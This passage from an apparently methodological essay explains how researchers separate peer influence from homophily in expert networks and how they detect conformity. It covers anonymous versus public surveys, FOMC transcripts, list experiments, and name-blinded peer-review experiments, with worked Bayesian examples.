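Christian Steglich, Tom Snijders and Michael Pearson developed another approach, which uses repeated surveys to model how ties and views change together. If Ann and Ben were strangers who agreed in 2022 and became co-authors by 2024, that counts towards homophily. If they were co-authors who disagreed in 2022 and agreed by 2024, that counts towards influence. The model treats the period between surveys as a series of small steps, in each of which one person may add or drop a tie or shift their view, and estimates which kinds of step best explain the changes. *Empirical Models of Social Learning in a Large, Evolving Network* similarly separates ties that form or break because of people's attributes from attributes that spread through ties.

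The order of events helps less than it seems to. Ann and Ben may have become co-authors because both were cautious, and each may then have come to doubt the additive independently. Shalizi and Thomas note that these models assume the measured traits capture everything that links ties to views. Christakis and Fowler say their own samples were too large for these models, and criticise a study of Facebook users that began with 1,600 people and analysed only 200. A survey from a single year doesn't show the order of events. *Homophily-adjusted social influence estimation* (2024) warns that separating the two causes then takes strong assumptions, and that the standard model for such data leaves out unobserved homophily entirely.

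### Inferring the hidden trait from the network

If similar people form ties, the pattern of ties should contain information about the hidden trait. Shalizi and McFowland (2016), in *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations*, turned this idea into a method. It gives each person an estimated position in the network, such as membership of one of several tightly knit groups, and then fits an equation of this form:

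next belief = constant + a × own belief now + b × sum of colleagues' beliefs now + c × estimated position + noise

The coefficient b is the influence. Shalizi and McFowland proved that, under certain conditions, its estimate approaches the true value as the network grows. In a network made of distinct groups, the chance of putting anyone in the wrong group shrinks exponentially with the number of people. The proof requires that ties stay fixed during the study, that influence add up as in the equation, and that the positions capture everything that shapes ties. Any other lasting trait that affects beliefs must be unrelated to position. For instance, if Ann and Ben work together because both distrust industry, the method succeeds only if distrust also shows up in who else works with whom.

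Sweet and Adhikari (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Estimate Causal Peer Influence*, applied an extended version to the professional beliefs of teachers. In surveys in spring 2012 and spring 2013, staff in 14 American elementary schools named the colleagues they went to for advice about teaching and answered five questions on whether pupils should work out mathematics through guided exploration instead of direct instruction. The networks had 13 to 30 members each, 329 in all.

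In one school, the number of teachers scoring above the overall 2012 average rose from 17 in the first year to 23 in the second. In another, the number scoring below that average rose from 15 to 22. These raw scores look like the result of teachers influencing one another, but a new head teacher or a training course could also shift scores across a whole school.

Um and colleagues placed each teacher at a point in an abstract space, so that teachers who were close together were more likely to seek each other's advice. They then estimated how a teacher's 2013 score depended on her advisers' average score in 2012, controlling for her position. They pooled information across the schools and didn't assume that the advisers' effect was linear. They concluded that ignoring hidden similarity can make influence look either larger or smaller than it is, and that considerable uncertainty remains either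 way. That uncertainty is probably to be expected in networks of about 25 people, because the mathematical guarantee applies to large networks, and many scientific specialities are not much larger than these schools.

### How much could a hidden trait explain?

A researcher can ask whether any trait could produce the observed pattern, without measuring the trait itself. Wittek, Darányi and Nelhans (2016), in *Ruling Out Static Latent Homophily in Citation Networks*, did this for scholars in library and information science. They collected 43,168 items published from 1945 onwards in 20 leading journals and built a co-author network of 45,904 people. For each author and each possible reference, they recorded whether the author cited it in each of three successive periods. A pair of co-authors can therefore show any of 64 patterns for a given reference.

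Wittek and colleagues then assumed that co-authors cite similar papers only because they share a lasting interest. On this assumption, an author's chance of starting or stopping to cite a paper stays the same from one period to the next, which limits how closely two authors' citation histories can match. Physicists use similar reasoning to show that no hidden property fixed in advance can explain certain correlations between particles. Wittek's team tested 37 overlapping stretches of 5, 10 or 30 years, and the observed patterns broke the limit in 34 of them.

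The test rules out only a fixed shared interest as the sole cause. Scholars' interests change, and two people who never speak may both start citing a paper when it comes out and stop when it goes out of date. Co-authors who keep writing together also share reference lists automatically. Scholars can also cite a paper without believing it, and Wittek and colleagues accept that fashion or reputation may be at work.

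Sensitivity analysis, which Elizabeth Ogburn's review *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) recommends when an estimate rests on doubtful assumptions, gives a more graded answer. Let a be how many times more likely people with the hidden trait are to doubt the additive. Let b be how many times more common the trait is among people whose colleague doubted it than among people whose colleague didn't. A standard formula from epidemiology gives the most that the trait could inflate the apparent effect of a colleague:

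maximum inflation = a × b ÷ (a + b − 1)

In the example of Ann and Ben, a is 4 and b is about 3.3, so the trait could inflate the ratio up to 2.1-fold. Ann was 1.55 times as likely to start doubting if Ben had doubts, so the trait could explain that whole increase. If a and b were both 1.5, the trait could inflate the ratio at most 1.125-fold, and influence would have to account for an increase of at least 38 per cent.

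Tyler VanderWeele applied this kind of analysis to the obesity dispute. Christakis and Fowler report that he found the effects for obesity and quitting smoking reasonably robust, unlike those for acne, headaches and height. That makes their obesity result more credible than the placebo test alone would suggest.

*Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily* (Clark, 2026) applied newer bounds to votes in the US House of Representatives. The House rejected a bank rescue on 29 September 2008 and passed an amended version four days later, after 58 members switched from no to yes. The voting of members with ties to each other suggested that they had influenced each other's votes. This result held when the hidden similarity between those members was assumed to be mild, but not when it was assumed to be moderate or strong. Politicians choose their allies partly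 by ideology, so assuming only mild similarity is questionable. It is also questionable for experts who belong to rival schools of thought. Clark's bounds also don't cover hidden traits that change between the two votes, and some members' judgment of the crisis may have changed in that time.

### Assigning colleagues at random

In a 2009 blog post on the placebo test, *Is Height Contagious?*, Jens Hainmueller describes the ultimate test as one in which something other than people's own choices decides their social ties. Suppose an institute assigns new toxicologists to shared offices by lottery. Ann's temperament would then be statistically unrelated to Ben's. In the earlier example, if Ben had no influence on Ann, her chance of starting to doubt would be 32 per cent whatever he thought. Any difference would therefore have to come from sharing an office with him.

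Even then, his opinion may not be the cause. Cautious people may also run different experiments or own different books, and a lottery assigns Ann all of this along with his opinion. An experimenter can avoid this problem by randomising the information that colleagues pass on instead of the colleagues themselves. Christakis and Fowler cite a randomised trial of 61 million Facebook users that found significant influence between them. Such trials show that influence exists, but receiving a message on Facebook is very different from spending a decade in the same laboratory. An officemate assigned by lottery also probably influences a student less than a supervisor she chose because she admired him, so a study that found no influence between officemates wouldn't show that a whole field is free of conformity.

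Shalizi and Thomas suggest a test for influence that doesn't require an experiment. The researcher randomly splits the experts into two halves, ignoring all ties, and tries to predict one half's present beliefs from the other half's earlier ones, then repeats this with many splits. Because she never selects people by their ties, the path through the collider stays closed, and in their model any predictive power would indicate influence. They warn that the test may detect very little, since most randomly chosen pairs have never met. In a real field, news that reached some experts before others would produce a false positive.

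### Influence that travels through good arguments

Suppose a lottery does show that Ann came to doubt the additive because of Ben. He may have pointed out a flaw in the rat study, or she may have assumed he knew best or wanted to get on with the person at the next desk. The estimated influence is the same in each case, but only the first is how an evidence-driven consensus should form.

One clue is whether influence moves people towards more accurate answers, as it did when Becker and colleagues gave everyone the same number of ties. Checking this requires questions with known answers. Another clue is what the two people told each other. If a researcher asks Ann why she changed her mind, and she can explain the flaw and how it affects the result, that is some evidence that an argument persuaded her, although she may have learned it after adopting the conclusion.

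Finding no influence wouldn't by itself show that the experts agree because of the evidence, either. In the example with the hidden trait, nobody copied anybody, but the toxicologists' beliefs still depended on their temperament. Selective entry can have the same effect, for instance if people take up work on AI risk because they were already worried about it. A researcher who has ruled out influence still has to find out whether the experts would change their minds if the evidence changed.

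## Comparing what experts say anonymously with what they say in public

If Ann pretends to share her officemate Ben's doubts about the additive to keep the peace, a researcher may find out by asking her again in a way that keeps her answer secret.

The economist Timur Kuran based his theory in *Private Truths, Public Lies* on the difference between private and public views. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* explains that, in Kuran's terms, a person's private preference is what she would express without social pressure, and her public preference is what she actually conveys to others. Preference falsification means expressing a public preference that differs from the private one. The term also covers factual beliefs, so it applies to a toxicologist who doubts that an additive is safe but calls it harmless at conferences.

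In a passage reproduced in the essay *Quick Take*, Kuran argues that people get satisfaction from showing integrity, which they give up when they conceal what they think. An expert will therefore misrepresent her view only if the social reward is worth more to her than that satisfaction. Anonymity removes the reward but leaves her evidence unchanged, so a gap between anonymous and public answers points to normative influence.

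Falsification can also sustain itself, because each doubter who calls the additive harmless makes other doubters feel more alone. This can lead to pluralistic ignorance, in which most members misjudge what most others believe. Kuran used this to help explain why communist governments could look secure for decades and then collapse suddenly.

### Ways of getting a private answer

The simplest method is to assign experts at random to an anonymous survey or a named one, because people who volunteer for an anonymous survey may differ from those who are happy to sign their answers. Suppose 40 per cent of 200 toxicologists say anonymously that they doubt the additive is safe, and 25 per cent of another 200 say so under their own names. The gap is 15 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to 24.

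Comparing the percentage of experts who support a claim anonymously with the percentage who support it in public can miss conformity, because opposite misstatements cancel out. If 20 industry toxicologists hide their doubts in public and 20 university toxicologists hide their confidence, the two percentages will match even though 40 people have misrepresented their views. The method also fails if experts don't believe the promise of anonymity. In a small field, a respondent's age, employer and specialism may be enough to identify her.

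A list experiment protects people even from the researcher. She gives one random group four harmless statements, such as "I reviewed a paper this month", and asks only how many are true of them. Another group gets the same four statements plus "I doubt that the additive is harmless". If the first group averages 2.1 and the second averages 2.4, the extra statement must account for the difference:

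2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3

About 30 per cent of toxicologists therefore doubt the additive, although the researcher can't tell which ones. The exception is anyone who answers "five", which reveals her doubts, so the harmless statements should rarely all be true of the same person. If only 12 per cent admit to doubts when the researcher asks them directly, about 18 per cent appear to be hiding them.

This calculation assumes that people count the sensitive statement honestly and that its presence doesn't change how they answer the others. The estimate is also imprecise. With 200 people in each group and a typical spread of answers (a standard deviation of 1), the true figure could easily be 10 or 50 per cent rather than 30. Careless answers also bias the estimate. Someone who picks a number at random averages 2 on the four-statement list and 2.5 on the five-statement list, so a group of careless people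 would appear to contain 50 per cent doubters even if none of them had doubts.

In a randomized response survey, each toxicologist secretly flips a coin before answering whether she doubts the additive. If it lands heads, she says "yes" whatever she thinks. If it lands tails, she tells the truth. A "yes" therefore reveals little about her, but the researcher can still work out the overall share:

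share who say "yes" = 0.5 + 0.5 × share who doubt

If 60 per cent say "yes", the estimated share with doubts is 20 per cent. But some people may dislike saying "yes" even when the coin requires it. If one in ten always says "no", only 54 per cent will say "yes" and the estimate will fall to 8 per cent.

Researchers can also measure pluralistic ignorance by asking experts to predict their colleagues' answers and comparing the predictions with the actual answers. Wrong predictions don't prove that anyone is hiding a view, but they show that experts misjudge the views they would be disagreeing with.

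### When central bankers learned that outsiders would read their words

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. In *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2025) assembled transcripts of its meetings from 1966 to 1990. Gorodnichenko, a member of that team, reports in a column on historical transcripts that the committee's statements usually sounded unanimous but its internal debates rarely were. Members disagreed about policy more because they had different beliefs about how monetary policy affects the economy than because they disputed the data.

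Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, used transcripts from 1989 to 1997 to compare what members said with how they voted. By her corrected figures, members without a vote disagreed aloud with Chairman Alan Greenspan's interest-rate proposal 19.3 per cent of the time, and members with a vote 11.8 per cent. The official dissent rate was 7.5 per cent.

Not all of this gap is falsification, because a member can vote for a policy without claiming that it is the best one. Meade suggests that members may not have thought a small disagreement worth a formal dissent, or may have feared that frequent dissents would weaken the institution.

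Members spoke in these earlier meetings without expecting outsiders to read their exact words. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed they then erased the tapes. Staff did record over the tapes, but they kept typed transcripts. Most members learned of the transcripts in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members could expect the same for future ones. Greenspan had warned Congress that publicity would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

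Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, treated this surprise as a natural experiment. They found that members became less willing to voice dissent, both about the current interest rate and about the "bias", the committee's signal of where rates might go next.

Comparing the years before and after 1993 can mislead, because the economy and the topics that members had to discuss also changed. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) therefore compared newer members with experienced ones in the same meetings. A recession affects what both groups talk about, but publicity should affect newer members more because they have more to gain or lose from their reputations. The main analysis covered the 19 people who were members when the change happened, over the four years on either side of it.

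Hansen and colleagues used an algorithm that sorts words into topics to measure what each member talked about. They then used Meade's record of who had disagreed aloud to identify which topics were associated with dissent. They analysed the discussion of the economy, which members prepare for over several weeks, separately from the later discussion of strategy, in which members have to react to the chairman's proposal.

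After 1993, members in general used 53 per cent more numbers in the discussion of the economy. Hansen and colleagues found that newer members, compared with experienced ones, also cited more figures and covered more topics in that discussion, which suggests that publicity led them to prepare more thoroughly. In the discussion of strategy, the newer members interrupted less, covered fewer topics and used less of the language associated with dissent, so publicity seems to have made them more conformist too.

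To weigh better preparation against conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured how much each member's choice of topics influenced what others discussed later. Newer members became more influential after 1993, especially with Greenspan, so they concluded that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. Meade and Stasavage looked only at dissent, so they could not have seen this benefit. But influence over topics is an indirect measure of information, and it doesn't show that the committee set better interest rates.

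Members may also have moved their arguments out of the recorded meetings. Calomiris (2020) believes that they settle embarrassing disagreements beforehand. He notes that governors, who work in the same buildings as the chairman, cast only 4 of the 76 dissenting votes between 1994 and 2013, while regional bank presidents cast the rest. Over the longer period from 1957 to 2013, governors cast 208 dissents and presidents 241. Hansen and colleagues accept that the chairman met governors privately before meetings, but their results were stronger when they looked only at the presidents, who had fewer chances for such talks. Private talks therefore probably don't explain the main result, although they may explain why governors almost stopped dissenting.

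Even before 1993, the meetings were private rather than anonymous. Greenspan was in the room then and afterward, so the natural experiment measures only the effect of a wider audience, not how much members had already conformed to him.

### Students and psychology professors

Luca Braghieri used random assignment to study the gap directly, though among students rather than experts. In his plan for the first experiment, students first decided how much of a possible $100 prize to share with Athlete Ally, a group that campaigns for LGBTQ people in sport. They then answered a survey on social and political questions. He promised a random half that their answers would remain anonymous and hinted to the others that theirs might not stay private.

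*Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (Braghieri, 2024) reports that students expressed different views in public than in private, and that their public answers were less informative. *Political Opinions Under Pressure* (Orlando), an article from Braghieri's university, puts the loss of information at 30 to 50 per cent.

Experts' public statements can differ from their private views on average without listeners losing information. If all toxicologists exaggerated their confidence by 10 points in public, a listener who knew this could subtract 10 and recover their real confidence. But suppose 40 of 100 toxicologists doubt that the additive is harmless, and half of those 40 say in public that it is. The listener now hears 80 people call it harmless and can't tell which 20 of them don't believe it. Listeners who take all 80 at their word are misled even more. Braghieri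 found that audiences don't fully allow for the pressure on speakers.

For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues first interviewed 41 scholars to find out which conclusions psychologists regard as taboo. In late 2021 they invited 4,603 professors to an anonymous survey about ten of these conclusions, and 470 answered at least some of the questions. One of the ten was that evolution gave men and women different psychological characteristics. Professors rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that each conclusion was true, and how reluctant they would be to share their view in a professional setting.

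For each of the ten conclusions, some professors were certain it was true and others were certain it was false. For nine of them, professors who thought the conclusion more likely to be true were more reluctant to speak, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.50. The exception was the claim that academia discriminates against Black people, where professors who doubted the claim were more reluctant (a correlation of −0.56).

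When experts on one side of a question speak less openly than those on the other, a field's apparent consensus can be misleading even if nobody lies. Suppose 100 professors are evenly split over a conclusion, and 30 per cent of those who accept it say so publicly, compared with 60 per cent of those who reject it. A listener will hear 15 professors accept the conclusion and 30 reject it, so the field will seem to reject it by two to one.

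Tenured professors, whom universities can't easily dismiss, scored about the same for self-censorship as untenured ones (40.0 and 40.6). At the Federal Reserve, by contrast, newer members conformed more. Clark and colleagues suggest that tenure doesn't protect professors from what they fear most. On average, professors rated their risk of being attacked on social media at 64 out of 100, of being ostracized by colleagues at 55, and of losing their jobs at 18.

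Few professors said they wanted to punish anyone. Support for ostracising a scholar who reached the most taboo kind of conclusion averaged 15 out of 100, and support for shaming one on social media averaged 11. Professors may therefore overestimate how hostile their colleagues are, which would be pluralistic ignorance. But they may also be right to fear a small minority, since a few people are enough to start a campaign against someone.

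Clark and colleagues' survey measures how reluctant professors say they are to share their views, not how often they misstate them, because it did not compare anonymous answers with named ones. Only about 10 per cent of those invited took part. Clark and colleagues also warn that some professors may not have been fully candid even anonymously, and suggest collecting unmarked paper forms in sealed envelopes at conferences. If professors who believe taboo conclusions were the most likely to decline the survey or hide their views in it, the survey underestimates how many of them there are.

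### Guessing what colleagues think

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that produced chatbots. They asked the researchers whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements and what share of their colleagues they thought would agree. The results, reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), cover 327 people who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues, about 5 per cent of everyone who had done so.

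| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| The main ethical problems come down to data quality and accuracy | 25% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |
| Most NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
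| The field should draw more on other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks (standard tests of performance) | 88% | 65% |

The survey was done in 2022, before ChatGPT, so it isn't a guide to what researchers think about scaling now, but its method is still useful. A researcher who doubted then that scaling was enough was in an 83 per cent majority, but she might have thought that half the field disagreed with her. Michael et al. worry that such mistakes lead young researchers to avoid topics they wrongly believe their colleagues don't value.

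Part of the mismatch may be an artefact. People who have no idea what their colleagues think tend to guess near 50 per cent, so they appear to misjudge any opinion that a large majority holds or rejects. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this, and the average predictions in the table are all fairly close to 50 per cent.

The answers to another question are harder to explain in this way. Michael and colleagues asked where the most influential advances of the next decade would come from, and the most popular answer, chosen by 33 per cent, was better ways of formulating problems and designing tasks. Only 12 per cent predicted that this answer would come first, whereas random guessing among the five options would have put it first about 20 per cent of the time. Respondents expected hardware and data scaling to be the most popular answer, so they probably did overestimate their colleagues' enthusiasm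 for scale.

That doesn't show that sceptics were hiding their views, because enthusiasts may have published more prominent papers or posted more on social media. Researchers did correctly recognise that their field was divided over whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-like abilities, should be a priority for them (58 per cent thought it should).

### Gaps without pressure, and pressure without gaps

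Careless answers can create a gap between anonymous and public responses even when nobody is hiding anything. Suppose 5 per cent of toxicologists doubt the additive is safe and all of them say so openly. If a fifth of the anonymous group tick "yes" or "no" at random, 14 per cent of that group will appear to have doubts (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50). A named group that answered carefully would show only 5 per cent, and the researcher would seem to have found hidden dissent. This much carelessness is plausible even among experts. In the NLP survey, 20 per cent of those who ranked the sources of future advances apparently filled in the ranking backwards, and Michael and colleagues had to reverse their answers.

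The researcher can check for carelessness by adding a question that nobody has a reason to lie about, such as the additive's boiling point. If answers to that question also differ between the two groups, something other than social pressure is affecting the answers.

Experts may also have honest reasons to say something different in public. Dellsén's doctor leaves her colleague's diagnosis out of her second opinion to try to keep it independent, so her public answer would differ from her anonymous one. A toxicologist who speaks for an agency may be stating its position rather than her own. Researchers should therefore use the same wording to ask both anonymous and public respondents for their personal views.

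Anonymous answers don't always reflect private beliefs either. Michael and colleagues think that answers to their survey fell somewhere between sincere belief and signalling, because some people may have been siding with a camp instead of judging the statement itself, which people can do even without an audience.

Conformity is harder to detect when experts have come to believe the accepted view, because their anonymous and public answers then match. *Acceptable Discourse* (Golman, 2020) presents a model in which social norms can change people's private opinions and factual beliefs through persuasion and motivated reasoning (reasoning towards a conclusion one wants to reach). A toxicologist who has defended the additive in public for ten years may have convinced herself that it is safe.

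*Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (Galindo-Silva, 2026) models a further possibility, that people stop forming views of their own. Judging established practice for oneself means asking awkward questions, and colleagues can't tell whether the questioner is being diligent or hostile. When many people ask questions, colleagues assume diligence and asking carries little risk, but when few do, colleagues suspect hostility, so fewer people keep judging for themselves. Eventually there is little private dissent left to hide. According to Galindo-Silva, Kuran anticipated this when he argued that lasting preference falsification corrupts private knowledge.

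Both models show what could happen rather than how often it happens among scientists, but they matter for interpreting a survey. If 95 per cent of toxicologists call the additive harmless both anonymously and in public, few of them are likely to be hiding doubts, provided that they trusted the promise of anonymity. But they may have stopped looking for reasons to doubt. In Galindo-Silva's model, protecting dissenters lets people express whatever independent judgment they already have, but lost independent judgment recovers only as people change their habits or new members arrive. Dissent could therefore take years to increase even after a field removed every penalty for it.

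## Experiments that hide or change the name behind an argument

Anonymous surveys can miss deference, so researchers also look for it by hiding or changing the name on an argument. They give every expert the same text, randomly choose which name appears on it, and compare how many experts agree under each name.

Suppose toxicologists all read the same argument that an additive is harmless, but each is randomly assigned a copy with either a prizewinner's name or a student's name on it. If 70 per cent accept the argument under the prizewinner's name and 50 per cent accept it under the student's, the name caused the 20-point gap. A name used this way is a status signal, which is information about who holds a view rather than a reason for it.

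### Economists rating the same statements under different names

Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries to rate 15 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some saw a statement attributed to a mainstream economist, others saw it attributed to a less mainstream thinker, and a third group saw no names.

Agreement averaged 3.6 when statements carried mainstream names. It was 0.26 points lower with less mainstream names (22 per cent of a standard deviation) and 0.41 points lower with no name (35 per cent). Agreement fell for 12 of the 15 statements when the name was less mainstream, and for all 15 when there was no name. One statement said that women in economics face real hurdles. Men agreed with it less when it was attributed to Diane Elson, a left-leaning economist and sociologist, than when it was attributed to the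 mainstream economist Carmen Reinhart. Women agreed with it equally in both cases.

The comparison with the no-name group is harder to interpret because those economists also read a note explaining that the researchers had left out the sources so that people would judge only the content. The note may have made them more critical.

At the end of the survey, 82 per cent of the economists said people should reject an argument only because of its substance. About 18 per cent said the author's views matter too. If only that 18 per cent had responded to the names, they would have had to shift by an average of about 1.4 points on a five-point scale to produce the 0.26-point average across all the economists. Many economists who said only content should count were therefore probably responding to names too.

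### Peer review with the names changed

Peer review is a more realistic setting, because reviewers usually read whole papers and their verdicts have consequences. In the best-known experiment, which is also one of the weakest, Peters and Ceci (1982) resubmitted twelve articles to the leading psychology journals that had already published them, using invented names and low-status institutions. According to *Publishing Without Journals* (2026), only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmission. Nine articles went through review, and the journals rejected eight of them, mostly for "serious methodological flaws".

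Peters and Ceci didn't resubmit any articles under their original names, so nobody knows how many the journals would have rejected with the names unchanged. If the journals accepted one submission in five at random, they would reject at least eight of nine articles 44 per cent of the time. Real reviewing is probably better than chance, but it is very inconsistent. After one machine-learning conference sent some papers through two parallel reviews, analysts estimated that a second round of reviewing would accept only 38 to 64 per cent of the papers accepted in the first.

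Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, included the comparison that Peters and Ceci lacked. At a conference on web search and data mining, they assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. They used the second pair's scores to measure each paper's quality. Among papers of equal measured quality, reviewers who saw names were more likely to favour those with prestigious authors:

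| Author | Odds of a favourable review multiplied by | A 30% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Famous researcher | 1.63 | 41% |
| Someone at a top university | 1.58 | 40% |
| Someone at a top company | 2.10 | 47% |

These figures may be too high. Two blind reviewers' scores for the same paper correlated at only 0.38, so the quality measure was noisy. If famous authors write better papers, and the blind scores capture only part of the difference, reviewers who see names will appear to favour famous authors even if they ignore the names. Reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted to review, and those who saw names preferred papers from top institutions, so the two groups may have matched papers to reviewers differently.

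Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, kept quality constant by having all reviewers judge the same finance paper. It was written by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, his former doctoral student. According to *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper's author is famous*, Smith had more than 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. Rejection was recommended by 23 per cent of reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 48 per cent of those who saw no name, and 65 per cent of those who saw only Inoua's. The effect is very large, but it comes from one paper and two authors who were far apart in status.

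An older trial gave a more mixed result. Rebecca Blank (1991) randomly assigned 1,498 submissions to an economics journal to review with or without names. In Tomkins and colleagues' summary, authors at top and bottom institutions did about equally well either way, while those in the middle did better when reviewers saw their names. (*Prestige over merit* (2025) instead reports that hiding names reduced acceptances from top-ranked institutions.)

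### When "et al." hid prominent names

In *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, Simcoe and Waguespack (2009) found a natural experiment at the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose members write technical standards for the internet. Staff announced every new proposal by email. Between 2000 and 2003, when they were busy, they often typed "et al." instead of listing all the authors, though the proposal's front page still listed everyone.

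Simcoe and Waguespack compared proposals by people who had chaired one of the organisation's working groups, a post similar to editing a journal, with proposals by everyone else. Their simplest model implies these publication rates for proposals that individuals submitted on their own initiative:

| | Names shown | Names hidden | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chair among the authors | 15.5% | 3.9% | 11.6 points |
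| No chair among the authors | 5.5% | 0.5% | 5.0 points |

Proposals without a chair also did worse, by 5.0 points, when "et al." hid names, probably because staff used the abbreviation most in the rush before meetings, when each proposal got less attention. Subtracting those 5.0 points from the drop for chairs' proposals leaves 6.6 points as the effect of a chair's name, or about two-thirds of the 10-point advantage chairs had when their names were visible. The published version, *Status, Quality, and Attention*, puts the share at up to three-quarters. The working paper's estimate depends on only 127 proposals in which "et al." hid a chair.

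A chair's name seems to have helped proposals partly by attracting readers. Members received about 80 documents a week, averaging 23 pages each, and they discussed a chair's proposal on more mailing lists if the announcement showed the chair's name. A name can therefore affect which arguments experts examine, as well as how they judge them. Drafts that working groups had in effect commissioned received more attention, and 47 per cent of them were published. Hiding a chair's name on these drafts made no measurable difference.

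### How much a name should count

A good track record is evidence, so a reader who follows Bayes' rule should take the author's name into account, and doing so is not necessarily bias. Suppose 80 per cent of a well-known toxicologist's arguments turn out to be sound, compared with 60 per cent of an unknown one's. Before reading a new argument from each, a colleague should think the well-known toxicologist's is 20 percentage points more likely to be sound.

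Now suppose she checks the argument herself, and her check gives the right verdict with probability p, whether the argument is sound or flawed. If she finds no flaw:

odds that the argument is sound = odds from the author's record × p ÷ (1 − p)

If she finds a flaw, she multiplies by (1 − p) ÷ p instead. The table shows the probability she should then assign to the argument being sound.

| Accuracy of her check | No flaw found: well-known author | No flaw found: unknown author | Flaw found: well-known author | Flaw found: unknown author |
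|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (worthless) | 80% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| 70% | 90% | 78% | 63% | 39% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% | 31% | 14% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 4% | 1.5% |

The name matters less as her check becomes more reliable, because she can judge the argument directly instead of guessing from the name. With a 99 per cent accurate check, the name hardly matters. But a weak check can briefly make the name matter more. If she finds a flaw using a 70 per cent accurate check, the gap between the authors grows to 24 points, because she has to consider whether she or the author made the mistake.

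This calculation assumes that the author's name doesn't affect how she checks the argument. If she reads the well-known author's argument less critically, she counts his reputation twice, in her starting odds and in her verdict.

Groups can also count a name too often even when each member uses it correctly. In the example, the well-known author's record gives him 2.67 times the unknown author's odds. If four reviewers each include his record in their verdicts, and an editor treats the verdicts as independent evidence, his advantage grows to about 51 times (2.67⁴). So even a reviewer who is right to trust a famous author can do better to report only what she found in the paper, as Dellsén's doctor does when giving a second opinion.

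Seeing authors' names might also make experts agree more. Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) describes research on a leading computer science conference, where reviewers' ratings of the same paper varied significantly more when they couldn't see the authors' names. If hiding the names caused this, some of the reviewers' earlier agreement came from a shared response to names. However, *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues, 2025), a later field experiment, found that showing names did little to make reviews more reliable.

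### Whether names make reviewers more accurate

If authors' names are useful evidence, reviewers who see them should be better at picking good papers. In *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, Uchida (2025) tested this at a computational neuroscience conference. She randomly assigned 245 reviewers to see authors' names or not, and had two reviewers from each group evaluate each of the 657 submissions. Five years later, she looked up the papers' citations and publication records.

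Reviewers who saw names scored work by non-students almost 0.25 standard deviations above work by students. Hiding names shrank that gap by more than 60 per cent, and the gap between higher- and lower-ranked institutions by about 30 per cent. The blind scores predicted a paper's later success as well as the scores from reviewers who saw names did. The papers that blind reviewers would have chosen were about as good as those that the other reviewers chose, and Uchida could rule out an average difference of more than five citations.

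This is good evidence that names added little at that conference. Reviewers saw only a two-page summary of each paper and could do little to check it, so an author's record should have been especially helpful. Prestige itself may also attract citations, which would make names look more useful than they are.

In a second experiment, Uchida asked reviewers to predict how papers would do. She concluded that mistaken beliefs about quality explained some of the student gap, but most of it came from other aims, particularly wanting good talks. Neither explained the institution gap. A conference can sensibly prefer authors who will give better talks, but that preference isn't a judgment about whether the paper is right.

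Pleskac and colleagues found something similar in 530 submissions to another conference. Reviewers who saw authors' names favoured papers with more senior co-authors, but ratings with and without names predicted eventual publication about equally well.

Names may have been a better guide to quality at the Internet Engineering Task Force. If chairs had got weak proposals published because of their names, those proposals should later have attracted fewer citations. Simcoe and Waguespack found little sign of this and tentatively concluded that names conveyed real information about quality. But their test compares averages, so a few excellent proposals by chairs could hide weaker ones that were barely accepted.

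For most of Javdani and Chang's statements, no later outcome can show who was right. They argued instead that if mainstream sources were objectively more credible, changing the name should affect economists of every political outlook in the same way. But replacing a mainstream name with a less mainstream one lowered agreement by 0.05 standard deviations among economists on the far left and by 0.36 among those on the far right.

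That pattern is strong evidence that economists respond to a source's camp, but it doesn't show that they break Bayes' rule. An economist who thinks left-wing colleagues have usually been wrong should trust them less, even if she is mistaken about their record. But if her only reason for thinking so is that they disagreed with her, she is using her own opinion as evidence for itself.

### Varying the argument and the name together

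A study that changes only the name on an argument can't show whether experts give the name too much weight, because it doesn't measure how well they can judge the argument. In a better design, researchers write a sound and a flawed version of the same argument, put each under a well-known and an unknown name, and randomly assign each expert to read one of the four combinations. Other groups read each version with no name, which shows how often experts can spot the flaw from the argument alone.

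A famous name can help the flawed version more than the sound one even when readers judge both carefully and rationally. Suppose readers know the track records from the earlier example and their checks are 90 per cent accurate. Averaged over all readers, including those who get the check wrong, the well-known name should raise belief in the sound version from about 85 to 91 per cent and in the flawed version from about 22 to 37 per cent. If the name instead raised belief in the flawed version by 30 points, the track records would justify only about half of that increase. To calculate this for real experts, a researcher needs to know both the authors' track records and the readers' accuracy.

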